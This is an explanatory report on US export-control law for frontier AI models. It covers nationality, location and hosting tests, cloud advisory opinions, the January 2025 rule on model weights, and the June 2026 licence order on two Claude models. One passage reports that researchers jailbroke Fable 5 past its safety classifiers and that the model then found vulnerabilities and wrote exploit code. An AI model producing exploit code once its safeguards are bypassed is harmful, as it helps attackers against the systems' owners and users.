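# Controlling Frontier AI by Nationality, Foreign Access and Hosting Location

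## How export law treats people, access and hosting

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or knowledge go to particular countries, people or uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. Since January 2025 the US government has tried several times to apply these rules to the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, and to the chips that run them. AI companies have added their own restrictions on who may open an account, and China has controls on its own AI staff and companies.

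These measures target one or more of four things: model weights, access through an application programming interface (API), rented chips and the knowledge of staff. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer, who cannot recall the copy. With API access, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and the user sends requests and receives outputs until the provider closes the account. Rented chips let a customer train or run a model in somebody else's data centre without taking delivery of any hardware. The engineers who build the models take their know-how with them wherever they go.

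Four tests are used to decide who gets access. A nationality test depends on citizenship or immigration status. A location test depends on where the user appears to be, and for companies it is often combined with an ownership test, which depends on who owns the firm, wherever it operates. A hosting test depends on where the weights or chips are. A use test ignores identity and depends on what an account does, such as how many requests it sends and of what kind. The tests often give different results for the same person. The EAR use nationality to decide some transfers and geography to decide others.

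### Export, release and the foreign person

The core definitions are in Part 734 of the regulations, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, and in BIS's glossary, *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*. Much of the wording dates from June 2016, when BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) introduced the current meanings of "foreign person", "technology" and "access information".

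The first question is whether an item, which can be a commodity, software or technology, is "subject to the EAR". Items in the United States and US-origin items anywhere in the world are subject to the EAR, with some exclusions. The most important exclusion for AI covers published information and software. Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

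Suppose a laboratory in California holds unpublished weights that are subject to the EAR. Sending the file out of the country by any means is generally an export (section 734.13), even if the recipient is the laboratory's own American employee. If a customer in London then sends the file on to Dubai, that is a reexport (section 734.14). If the London customer instead gives it to another firm in London, or puts it to a new use, that is an in-country transfer (section 734.16), because the end user or end use has changed within one foreign country.

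Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export", under section 734.13(a)(2). Under section 734.15, a release occurs when a foreign person's inspection, visual or otherwise, reveals the technology or source code, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. A conversation at a whiteboard can be a release, but walking past a locked server rack is not, because it reveals nothing. Releasing technology or source code abroad to someone from a third country is a deemed reexport.

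Section 734.19 covers access information, which includes decryption keys, network access codes and passwords. Anyone who hands over this information, knowing that it will lead to a release without the required licence, needs the same authorisation as for handing over the technology or software itself. An engineer who gives a colleague the credentials to a store of model weights with that knowledge therefore needs the same authorisation as if she had sent him the weights.

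An individual is a foreign person unless they are a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a "green card" holder) or a protected person such as a refugee. A Chinese citizen with a green card is therefore not a foreign person. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, contains the same exemption for permanent residents, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, which suggests that BIS could not remove the exemption just by changing its own definition. For companies, the definition depends on where the firm is incorporated or organised to do business, regardless of who owns it, so a Delaware company with a parent in Beijing is not a foreign person.

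Under section 734.13(b), a deemed export is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The separate US rules for arms exports are stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that a release under those rules counts as an export to every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency.

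For certain sections of the EAR, the glossary also defines a "U.S. person" to include anyone who is in the United States. One of these is section 744.6, which restricts what people may do to help foreign weapons programmes. A French engineer on a visa in Texas is therefore a U.S. person when she offers her services, even though she is a foreign person when she receives technology.

### Why it matters whether a model is technology or software

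The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code "but not object code". Berkeley Lab's *Above EAR99* quotes the EAR's definitions, in which source code is a convenient expression of a process that a programming system can turn into a form that equipment can execute, and object code is that executable form. Programmers write and read source code, and users install object code, which is the compiled program. The distinction reflects what a person can learn, since reading the source code of a controlled simulation program shows someone how it works and could let them build another, while running the compiled version shows only what it does.

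The exemption lets an employer in Texas give the French engineer a compiled program to use there, but it does not cover emailing the program to France, because actually sending any kind of item out of the United States is an export.

Model weights are hard to classify as either technology or object code. No programmer wrote them, and nobody can read a process from them as they could from source code. They are a very large table of numbers that a separate program loads and multiplies, not instructions for a processor. If weights are technology, a laboratory makes a deemed export to every employee on a work visa who can inspect them, and it needs a licence if the rules require one for that employee's country. If they are object code, the laboratory could give the French engineer in Texas the whole file, and the licence question would arise only when the file left the country.

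The definition of technology does not by itself settle whether an AI model counts. Technology is information necessary for the development, production, use, operation or repair (among other things) of an item, so the information must be for some item. A note to the definition lists "models" among the forms such information can take, along with blueprints and formulae. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq in 2026, traced the word back to at least 1996, long before anyone could have used it to mean a language model.

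In January 2025, BIS classified certain model weights as technology by adding them to its control list as 4E091, where the E stands for technology (software is D). The entry was still in the August 2026 text of Part 734, although by then the government had a policy of not enforcing the rule that created it. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that the rule covered only weights and did not address whether a model as such is technology. The classification of a weights file does not automatically apply to a service built on it.

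### Use over a network: the opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

Most users never receive the model file. They send a request to a data centre, where a computer runs the model and sends back text. Whether that exchange exports anything is an old question about cloud computing. BIS answered it in three advisory opinions, which are letters to companies, long before the question arose for AI.

The first, BIS (2009), was a reply to a company that had asked about selling computing power over the internet. BIS wrote that providing computational capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider is also not the exporter if the user later exports data produced on the machines. A provider therefore did not need to ask about a customer's nationality.

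BIS cautioned that a provider makes an ordinary export if it sends the customer software that is subject to the EAR, or manuals and technical help that are not publicly available. Section 744.6 also still applies to a provider who knows that the service will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. For the missile rule, BIS told the provider to consider the user's location. It said nationality was irrelevant because the restriction covers activities in or by the listed countries, not their nationals who live elsewhere. The Treasury Department's sanctions rules might also require a licence.

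Part of the 2009 letter concerns an existing nationality test for remote computing. License Exception APP, a standing permission, allowed certain computers to be exported on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had no access to them, "either physically or computationally". The company objected that a cloud shifts work among many machines, so nobody can tell which user is on which one. BIS agreed that the condition was impractical there and held that it did not apply where a service could not distinguish access to individual systems. The ban still applied to a single identifiable computer, and BIS did not argue against screening by nationality itself.

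In January 2011 BIS considered whether a cloud provider makes a deemed export when its foreign network administrators may be able to see controlled technology that customers store. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) quotes the opinion, which reasoned that a provider who is not an exporter cannot be making a deemed export when a foreign administrator monitors user-generated material. Clif Burns, the lawyer who wrote the post, thought this got the concept backwards, because the deemed-export rule is meant to catch a person who exports nothing in the ordinary sense but lets a foreign national see controlled technology. He has a point, and he also noted that the opinion left open what happens to the customer whose data the administrator sees. Providers have still relied on the conclusion, and Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance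 Programs* gives it as the reason they need no deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff. It helps an AI laboratory less than a cloud company, because BIS was discussing customers' material and a laboratory's most sensitive files are its own.

Of BIS's opinions, the *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) deals with the case closest to an AI service, an online shop whose customers use an application in the cloud without downloading it. A foreign user sends data to a US server and gets processed data back. BIS concluded that no software had been exported, even for certain encryption software that would otherwise have needed a licence for some foreign government users. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this a literalist view, since the user gets what a copy on her own hard drive would give her, apart from a slight lag on a poor connection.

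On that reasoning, a person in Paris who queries a model on a server in Virginia receives no software. But BIS added that there "may be export of technology in this context". A chatbot's answer is information as well as processed data, so an answer containing controlled manufacturing know-how might itself be an export of technology. This caveat mattered little in 2014, because most applications then returned only a version of what the user had put in. It matters much more for a model that can write out a design the user did not have.

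Hosting location can also determine whether a file has been exported. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, sorts the cases by where the servers and the user are. A user in the United States who saves a controlled file to a cloud server abroad has exported it, much as if she had emailed it there. The 2016 revision softened this rule. Under section 734.18, sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if it stays encrypted from end to end to a set standard, nobody else holds the means of decryption, and the sender does not intentionally store it in a country in Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. If a file meets the encryption conditions, its export status under the EAR therefore depends only on where the sender intentionally stores it.

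These opinions carry little formal weight. Section 734.3(d) bars anyone from relying on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR, BIS tells applicants that its responses do not bind it to issue a licence in future, and the 2009 letter ends with a warning that different facts may lead to different obligations. In practice, however, an industry grew up relying on them. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) observed that no other principal US export agency had issued formal guidance on cloud computing. BIS's *Advisory Opinions* includes all three letters in its selection of opinions of general interest, and they were still there when Mayer Brown wrote in mid-2026.

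Those lawyers also support the narrow reading by citing the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. They argue that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. A pending bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, though this one is somewhat stronger because BIS itself had pressed for it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Congress had not passed the bill by November 2026, when BIS issued a rule on rented AI chips that departs from the 2009 position anyway.

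### Is-informed letters

BIS normally changes the law by publishing a rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The rule binds everyone whose transactions it covers, and BIS often invites comments on it. BIS can act faster by informing one company or university, in an "is-informed" letter, that specified transactions now need a licence.

According to BIS (2024) guidance to industry, an is-informed letter can cover particular items going to particular recipients or countries, or particular activities of U.S. persons. It must state its scope, the policy BIS will follow in reviewing applications, and how to apply. Anyone who receives a letter and goes ahead without the licence violates the EAR and faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for breaking a published rule. BIS also sends milder letters. A "supplier list" letter names foreign parties who may be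 diverting goods, and a "red flag" letter warns a company that one of its customers may already have passed goods on illegally. A company that receives one of these must make checks and may ship once it resolves the concern, whereas a company that receives an is-informed letter must apply for a licence even if its checks on the customer find no problem.

Is-informed letters can restrict items that are not on the control list, and can do so before any rule is issued. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reports that chip companies received them in 2022, before a rule issued on 7 October that year restricted many chip-related exports to China. The lawyer in that report complained that one firm may have to stop selling a product while a competitor that received no letter can continue.

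A larger wave followed in May 2025, reaching sellers of chip-design software, certain chemicals and machinery. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025) also cites an unnamed trade consultant who said BIS was suspending some clients' existing China-related licences, including deemed-export licences. If that is right, BIS can withdraw by notice the permission a foreign employee needs to do her job. BIS did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

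The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by letter, which lets it act quickly when an official thinks a danger is days away. But outsiders may not see the text, and other companies have to guess whether the reasoning would apply to them. In June 2026 the department used such a letter to require a licence for any foreign person's access to two models from Anthropic, the US developer of Claude.

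### Three users, and what a provider knows about them

A French citizen on a work visa in Texas, a Chinese citizen with US permanent residence in California, and a US citizen living in Paris might all want to use the same model. Four rules that sound roughly alike would each group them differently.

| Rule | French citizen, Texas | Chinese citizen with green card, California | US citizen, Paris |
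|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign persons (EAR definition) | Refused | Admitted | Admitted |
| US citizens only | Refused | Refused | Admitted |
| No citizens of China | Admitted | Refused | Admitted |
| Users in the United States only | Admitted | Admitted | Refused |

The French citizen is still a foreign person even if she has lived in Austin for ten years, because a work visa is not permanent residence. If a colleague in Texas shows her controlled source code, that is a deemed export to France, which needs a licence if the EAR require one for sending that code there. The same colleague can show the code to the Californian without exporting it, because section 734.18 exempts transfers within the United States to people who are not foreign persons. But if the Californian takes the code to Shanghai on a laptop, unencrypted, he has exported it to China regardless of his status.

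An American in Paris is not a foreign person, so showing technology to her is never a deemed export or reexport. Sending it to her from Texas is still an export to France, unless the encryption exemption applies. Once she has it, she may share it with another American in Paris. If a French colleague reads it, that is an in-country transfer because the end user within France has changed. If the colleague is Brazilian, it is a deemed reexport to Brazil.

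None of this arises if all three only send prompts to a server in the United States, at least under the 2014 reasoning and subject to its caveat about technology. But if the provider copies the weights to a data centre in Ireland to serve Paris faster, the copying is itself an export to Ireland, whoever later uses the copy, assuming the weights are subject to the EAR and the encryption exemption does not apply.

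Ownership can override all of it. Suppose the Californian works for a US-incorporated subsidiary of a Beijing company. Neither he nor his employer is a foreign person under the EAR, but an AI company that refuses Chinese-owned customers will still reject the account. US chip controls also apply to the subsidiary because, as WilmerHale's lawyers explain, they cover companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever those companies operate.

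A provider can usually see four pieces of evidence about a user, which were collected for billing and security. The network address gives an apparent location, which is the United States for the first two users and France for the third, unless one of them uses a virtual private network to substitute an address elsewhere. The payment card shows the country of the issuing bank. The French engineer may well pay with an American card, and so may the woman in Paris, whose card would then contradict her network address. A phone number carries a country code, but people keep their numbers when they move. The employer, often visible from a work email address, is the only one of the four that bears on ownership, and tracing the subsidiary to its parent in Beijing requires a search of company registers.

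None of these includes citizenship or immigration status. A provider would have to ask for documents, and a passport alone would misclassify the Californian, whose green card exempts him. Employers already check identity and work papers when they hire, so a nationality rule is workable for a laboratory's staff but hard to apply to millions of accounts. A test of use is easier to apply to accounts because the provider already holds the request logs. An account that sends a hundred thousand near-identical queries stands out regardless of its owner's nationality, but three people asking ordinary questions look the same.

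The EAR contain a precedent for adequate online checks. For downloads of certain encryption software, section 734.17 lists fairly light precautions: check the internet address of each receiving system outside a few allied countries for signs of a foreign government, such as ".gouv" or ".mil"; notify the recipient that the software is controlled; and obtain an acknowledgement, which may be electronic. The EAR's definition of "knowledge" sets a heavier standard. It includes awareness of a high probability, which BIS can infer from a person's wilful avoidance of facts. A provider with no duty to ask for passports can therefore still face liability if a payment record and a login history both point to the same prohibited location.

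## The January 2025 US rule on where model weights may be kept

The first attempt to put frontier models on the US control list dealt with where companies stored copies of the weights and who owned the storage site, and had little to do with who used the models. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which most people call the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, days before President Biden left office. Most of it limited exports of advanced AI chips, and a shorter part limited exports of model weights. Both parts started with a licence requirement for every country and then exempted many transactions. The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and they had until January 2026 to meet the security conditions on storage sites.

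### Which weights the rule covered

The control-list entry, 4E091, applied to closed models (those with unpublished weights) if their training took 10^26 or more operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but data collection and preparation did not.

BIS used training compute as a proxy for capability because researchers had found that the two tend to rise together. Developers also decide how much compute to use before training starts, so they would know early whether a model would need a licence. BIS accepted that better measures might be developed. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because companies already stored models below that level worldwide and foreign developers offered their own, so controlling those models would have achieved little.

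The usual estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The factor of 6 counts about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is about a third of the threshold, so the model's weights would need no licence under 4E091. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the threshold. Training it on 16 trillion tokens instead would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold.

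The formula counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token. Many large models consist of separate parts, called experts, and use only a few of them at a time. If the trillion-parameter model used only 100 billion parameters per token, the same training would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is far below the threshold, even though the file would be just as big.

The rule exempted open-weight models regardless of how much compute was used to train them. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that for now their benefits to small companies and independent safety researchers outweighed the risks. Companies could also train a published model further, up to a limit, without bringing it under the control. The rule's preamble puts that limit at 2 × 10^25 extra operations or 25 per cent of a figure tied to the best published model, whichever is higher.

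The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since there is little reason to steal a model no better than one available for free. The threshold could therefore move. BIS would determine how many operations it takes to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged on widely used benchmarks. If that number rose to 2 × 10^26, the trillion-parameter model in the example would no longer be controlled. The publisher's nationality made no difference, so a Chinese laboratory could have loosened the US rule by publishing its own weights.

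The exemption for publishing also let a US developer post covered weights online for anyone to download, including the Chinese government, even though it needed a licence to send the same file to a bank in São Paulo. BIS observed that developers kept the weights of their most advanced closed models private, and it was in effect relying on them to continue doing so.

The control also covered some models made entirely abroad. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), weights above the threshold were subject to the EAR if a foreign developer had trained or modified them on certain chips and servers that were also subject to the EAR. A French company that trained a large closed model in Paris on such chips would therefore have needed a US licence to send the weights to a Brazilian customer.

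### Who could hold a copy

The rule divided the world into three groups. The first was the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The second was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5, which include China. Everywhere else was in a middle group, including European Union members such as Poland and Portugal.

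For chips, the middle group got quotas. For weights, its companies fared no better than Chinese ones, because BIS would review applications from both with a presumption of denial. Companies with headquarters in the first group could use a standing permission, License Exception AIA, to hold weights at their own sites anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. The outcome for a US developer's covered weights therefore depended on both the owner of the site and its location:

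| Storage site | Treatment |
|---|---|
| US company's site in Texas | No export, so no licence |
| US company's site in Ireland | Exception available, with security conditions |
| US company's site in Brazil | Exception available, with security conditions |
| Brazilian company's site in Brazil | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Brazilian company's site in Ireland | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
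| US company's site in Shanghai | Licence needed, no exception |

The fifth row follows the regulation's wording, which bases the presumption of denial on where the end user is headquartered. The preamble bases it on the destination, which would favour the Brazilian company in Ireland, and BIS never had to decide between the two. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* combines them, describing a presumption of approval both for allied countries and for companies based in them.

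The chip rules also affected where companies could train their models. Large data-centre operators could apply for approved status, which let them build abroad without a licence for each chip shipment. An approved US operator had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put no more than 25 per cent outside the first group of countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. Approved operators also needed BIS's permission to train a model above the threshold outside the first group.

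### Conditions on storage sites

According to the law firm Perkins Coie, anyone sending weights under the exception had to make sure that the receiving site met security requirements for its building, computers and staff.

The site had to meet the standard that the US government sets for cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server areas could not have windows. The operator needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

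The weights had to sit on machines that no other organisation used. Operators also had to work out the data rate each connection to the weights needed for its legitimate purpose, and cap the connection at that rate. If someone could still copy out the weights in six months or less at the capped rate, the connection had to go through a narrow, well-defined API. At two bytes per parameter, the trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes, which would take six months to copy out at roughly 127 kilobytes a second. A busy chatbot service could easily send out text faster than that, so the API requirement would have applied to ordinary commercial services.

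The staff rules were based on work history. Nobody who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country or Macau could have unescorted access to the data centre. Former employees of companies based there needed extra vetting. An Irish citizen who had spent two years at a company in Shenzhen would have needed this vetting, while neither rule would have applied to a Chinese citizen who had only worked in Dublin.

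### Staff at home and users over a network

The deemed-export rule could have required licences for foreign staff who inspected the weights, but BIS exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or the 18 allied countries, whatever their nationality. A Chinese citizen on a work visa could therefore have examined the weights without a licence at a Californian laboratory, but would have needed one at the Texas office of an Indian company. A visiting researcher who was not a permanent employee of any company would probably have needed one too.

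BIS placed no new restrictions on API access. It argued that controlling the location of weights and chips would let people everywhere keep using the best models through apps and APIs. It also promised approved data-centre operators that it would not restrict such access abroad unless it imposed the same restrictions on computers in the United States. The rule did not stop a user in Shanghai from sending prompts to a covered model. The claim that a model itself, apart from its weights, is a controlled item first appeared in June 2026.

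BIS warned cloud companies that a foreign company could obtain model weights through its US subsidiary. For example, a US provider might train a covered model for the US subsidiary of an Indian group. Giving the subsidiary the finished weights is not an export, but the subsidiary could then send them to its parent. BIS told providers to treat such a job as a warning sign and ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

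### The arguments for and against

BIS based its argument mainly on the risk of theft. Unlike a stolen chip, stolen weights can be copied endlessly and sent anywhere. Whoever has the weights can also remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Other parts of a model are often public or easy to reconstruct, while producing new weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. BIS concluded that even a single leak to a terrorist group could have extreme consequences, and used this to justify a presumption that license applications would be denied.

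This is a good reason to protect weights, but the rule protected only some copies. Its conditions applied to exports. A laboratory that kept its only copy in Texas and sought no approval for foreign sites therefore had no new security duties, even though a thief who broke into its network would have got the same file.

The other argument was that the United States had leverage. Most of the computing power for frontier models depended on chips it could withhold, so BIS could offer access in return for cooperation. A middle-group country could double its chip quota by giving the US government security assurances, and its companies could get far more chips by accepting inspections and controls. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* suggests that the Trump administration might use export limits similarly, as leverage in trade talks.

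Most of the public opposition concerned the chip quotas. Each middle-group country could receive chips totalling 790 million TPP under licence from 2025 to 2027. TPP, or total processing performance, is the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, so the quota would be roughly 49,000 H100s per country. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Nvidia and AMD thought the limits could push countries towards Chinese suppliers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI. The European Commission objected that the rule would downgrade dozens of countries to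 second-tier status.

BIS expected the whole rule, including its chip controls, to produce about 800 extra filings, and estimated that an application would take 29.6 minutes. Even if every filing were an application, that would be only about 395 hours of work. The estimate covers filling in forms but not the guards, annual audits, dedicated machines and any lost sales, which would have made up nearly all the cost.

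### Shelved in 2025, rescinded in 2026

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The department argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. It also promised a replacement, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports.

The rule legally remained in place, although news reports described it as rescinded. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, later found that the department had only announced the start of a rescission. But the law firm Pillsbury notes that GAO considered the decision not to enforce the rule to be a rule itself under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, and BIS had not sent it. License Exception AIA, like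 4E091, was still in the government's online code, the eCFR, in late August 2026. For about 18 months, a US company that sent covered weights to an Indian customer without a licence would therefore have been breaking the regulation as written, protected only by the department's announcement.

BIS first tried to replace the January 2025 rule by sending a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, but withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, citing Reuters, describes a draft that would have required the largest foreign buyers of chips to invest in American data centres. BIS formally rescinded the January 2025 rule that November, as part of the rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. It released that rule on 16 November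 for publication on the 19th, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, so there is no evidence on whether its storage conditions would have prevented a theft, how often BIS would have overridden its own presumption of denial, or what a compliant site costs. The critics' prediction that countries would turn to Chinese chips is also untested, as is the Commerce Department's forecast about innovation. The rule's text does show how BIS thought a control on weights could work when it had time to design one. It exempted most laboratory staff and all API users, and relied on ownership and physical security instead. Chipmakers and partner governments opposed the rule strongly enough to help stop it before they had spent anything on compliance. Their complaints were mainly about chips, so the weight control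 may have been dropped largely because it was in the same document.

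## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

The January 2025 rule controlled copies of model weights but did not restrict API users. The Commerce Department went much further on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person received its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers worldwide. Lutnick withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had decided whether he had the power to impose it.

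### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work.

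Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that got past these safeguards. According to Anthropic, the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government issued the order after learning of Amazon's report.

The two sides disagree about what happened in between. On ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast recorded a few days later, the host said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had phoned the administration on Thursday 11 June. Before a House committee in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

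David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this account with the company's. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), posted on the night of the order, mentions no such request. In it, the company complains that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

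The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. By late evening it had disabled both models for everybody, while its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday, and talks continued daily.

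Lutnick eased the order in a second letter, on Friday 26 June. It exempted Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and government agencies named in an annex, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with the weaker safeguards came back first, but only to users whom the government had approved by name.

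On 30 June Lutnick announced on X that he had withdrawn the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his post, which attributes the decision to a BIS evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. He did not say what had changed. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. The approved US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over its remaining Glasswing partners, though it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

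### What the letter covered

The Commerce Department did not publish the June 12 letter. For three days the public had only Anthropic's account that the government had told it to suspend all access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign national employees. Reporters then obtained copies. Bloomberg published the text on June 16, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order.

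The order's wording is broader than Anthropic's summary of it. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter as requiring a licence to export, reexport or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Reuters read its copy the same way. Either the recipient's nationality or the destination could therefore trigger the licence requirement.

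The location test affects the US citizen living in Paris. By Anthropic's description, she could have kept using Fable 5 because she is not a foreign national. The letter's wording requires a licence for an export to France whoever receives it, so she would lose access too if answering her prompts counts as exporting the model. The Chinese citizen with a green card in California passes both tests, as does his employer, the US-incorporated subsidiary of a Beijing company. The order shut out Canadians but not Chinese-owned companies in Delaware, which is odd for a measure aimed at Chinese military intelligence.

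The quoted sentence does not mention access. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter covered four kinds of transaction: taking the model out of the United States, moving it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. Someone who types a question into a chat window receives no copy of the model, so none of these clearly describes using it through chat.

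Anthropic could in theory have secured the weights, kept foreign staff away from them and continued to answer foreign users' prompts, on the ground that BIS advisory opinions treat remote use as a service. But those opinions are not binding, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties. His department also plainly wanted foreign use to stop, so few companies would have tested the argument on a Friday evening.

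### Why every user lost access

Anthropic says it shut out its American customers as well because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official who worked on AI and chip controls, similarly said on ChinaTalk that serving the model even inside the United States would have meant verifying who each end user was.

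The order also covered foreign persons inside the country, so blocking foreign network addresses would not have been enough. Network addresses and payment cards do not show citizenship, so Anthropic would have had to ask every user for proof of it. Checking 100 million people in 90 minutes would mean about 18,500 checks a second.

Anthropic also could not identify many of the people using the models. Business customers build the models into their own products and internal tools, which send requests under the customer's account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a foreign employee or contractor could reach a controlled model indirectly, through a coding tool or an automated workflow. Anthropic could have verified that a customer was registered in Delaware and still not known that an engineer in Toronto was using the customer's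 software.

A fast and accurate check would still have made many mistakes at this scale. The figures that follow are an illustration, not data from Anthropic. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 20 million are US citizens or others who pass the nationality test, and 80 million are foreign persons. Suppose also that a check classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly. It misclassifies 1 million people in all:

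| Accuracy of the check | Foreign persons wrongly admitted | Eligible users wrongly refused | Total misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 99.9% | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 99.99% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

At 99 per cent accuracy, the service would admit 20.6 million people, about one in 26 of them a foreign person. If serving each foreign person is an unlicensed export, the company would make 800,000 such exports. The check would make 1 million errors in total however the users divide between Americans and foreign persons, but that division affects how many are wrong admissions and how many are wrong refusals. A stricter check would admit fewer foreign persons and refuse more Americans. Anthropic chose the strictest possible option, refusing everybody, which would wrongly admit no one and wrongly refuse 20 million users.

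The exemption of 26 June avoided the problem by using a list of organisations instead of a nationality test. A listed organisation's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 too, so nobody had to collect passports. This works for a hundred institutions with known addresses and security departments, but not for a consumer service.

### Whether the department had the authority

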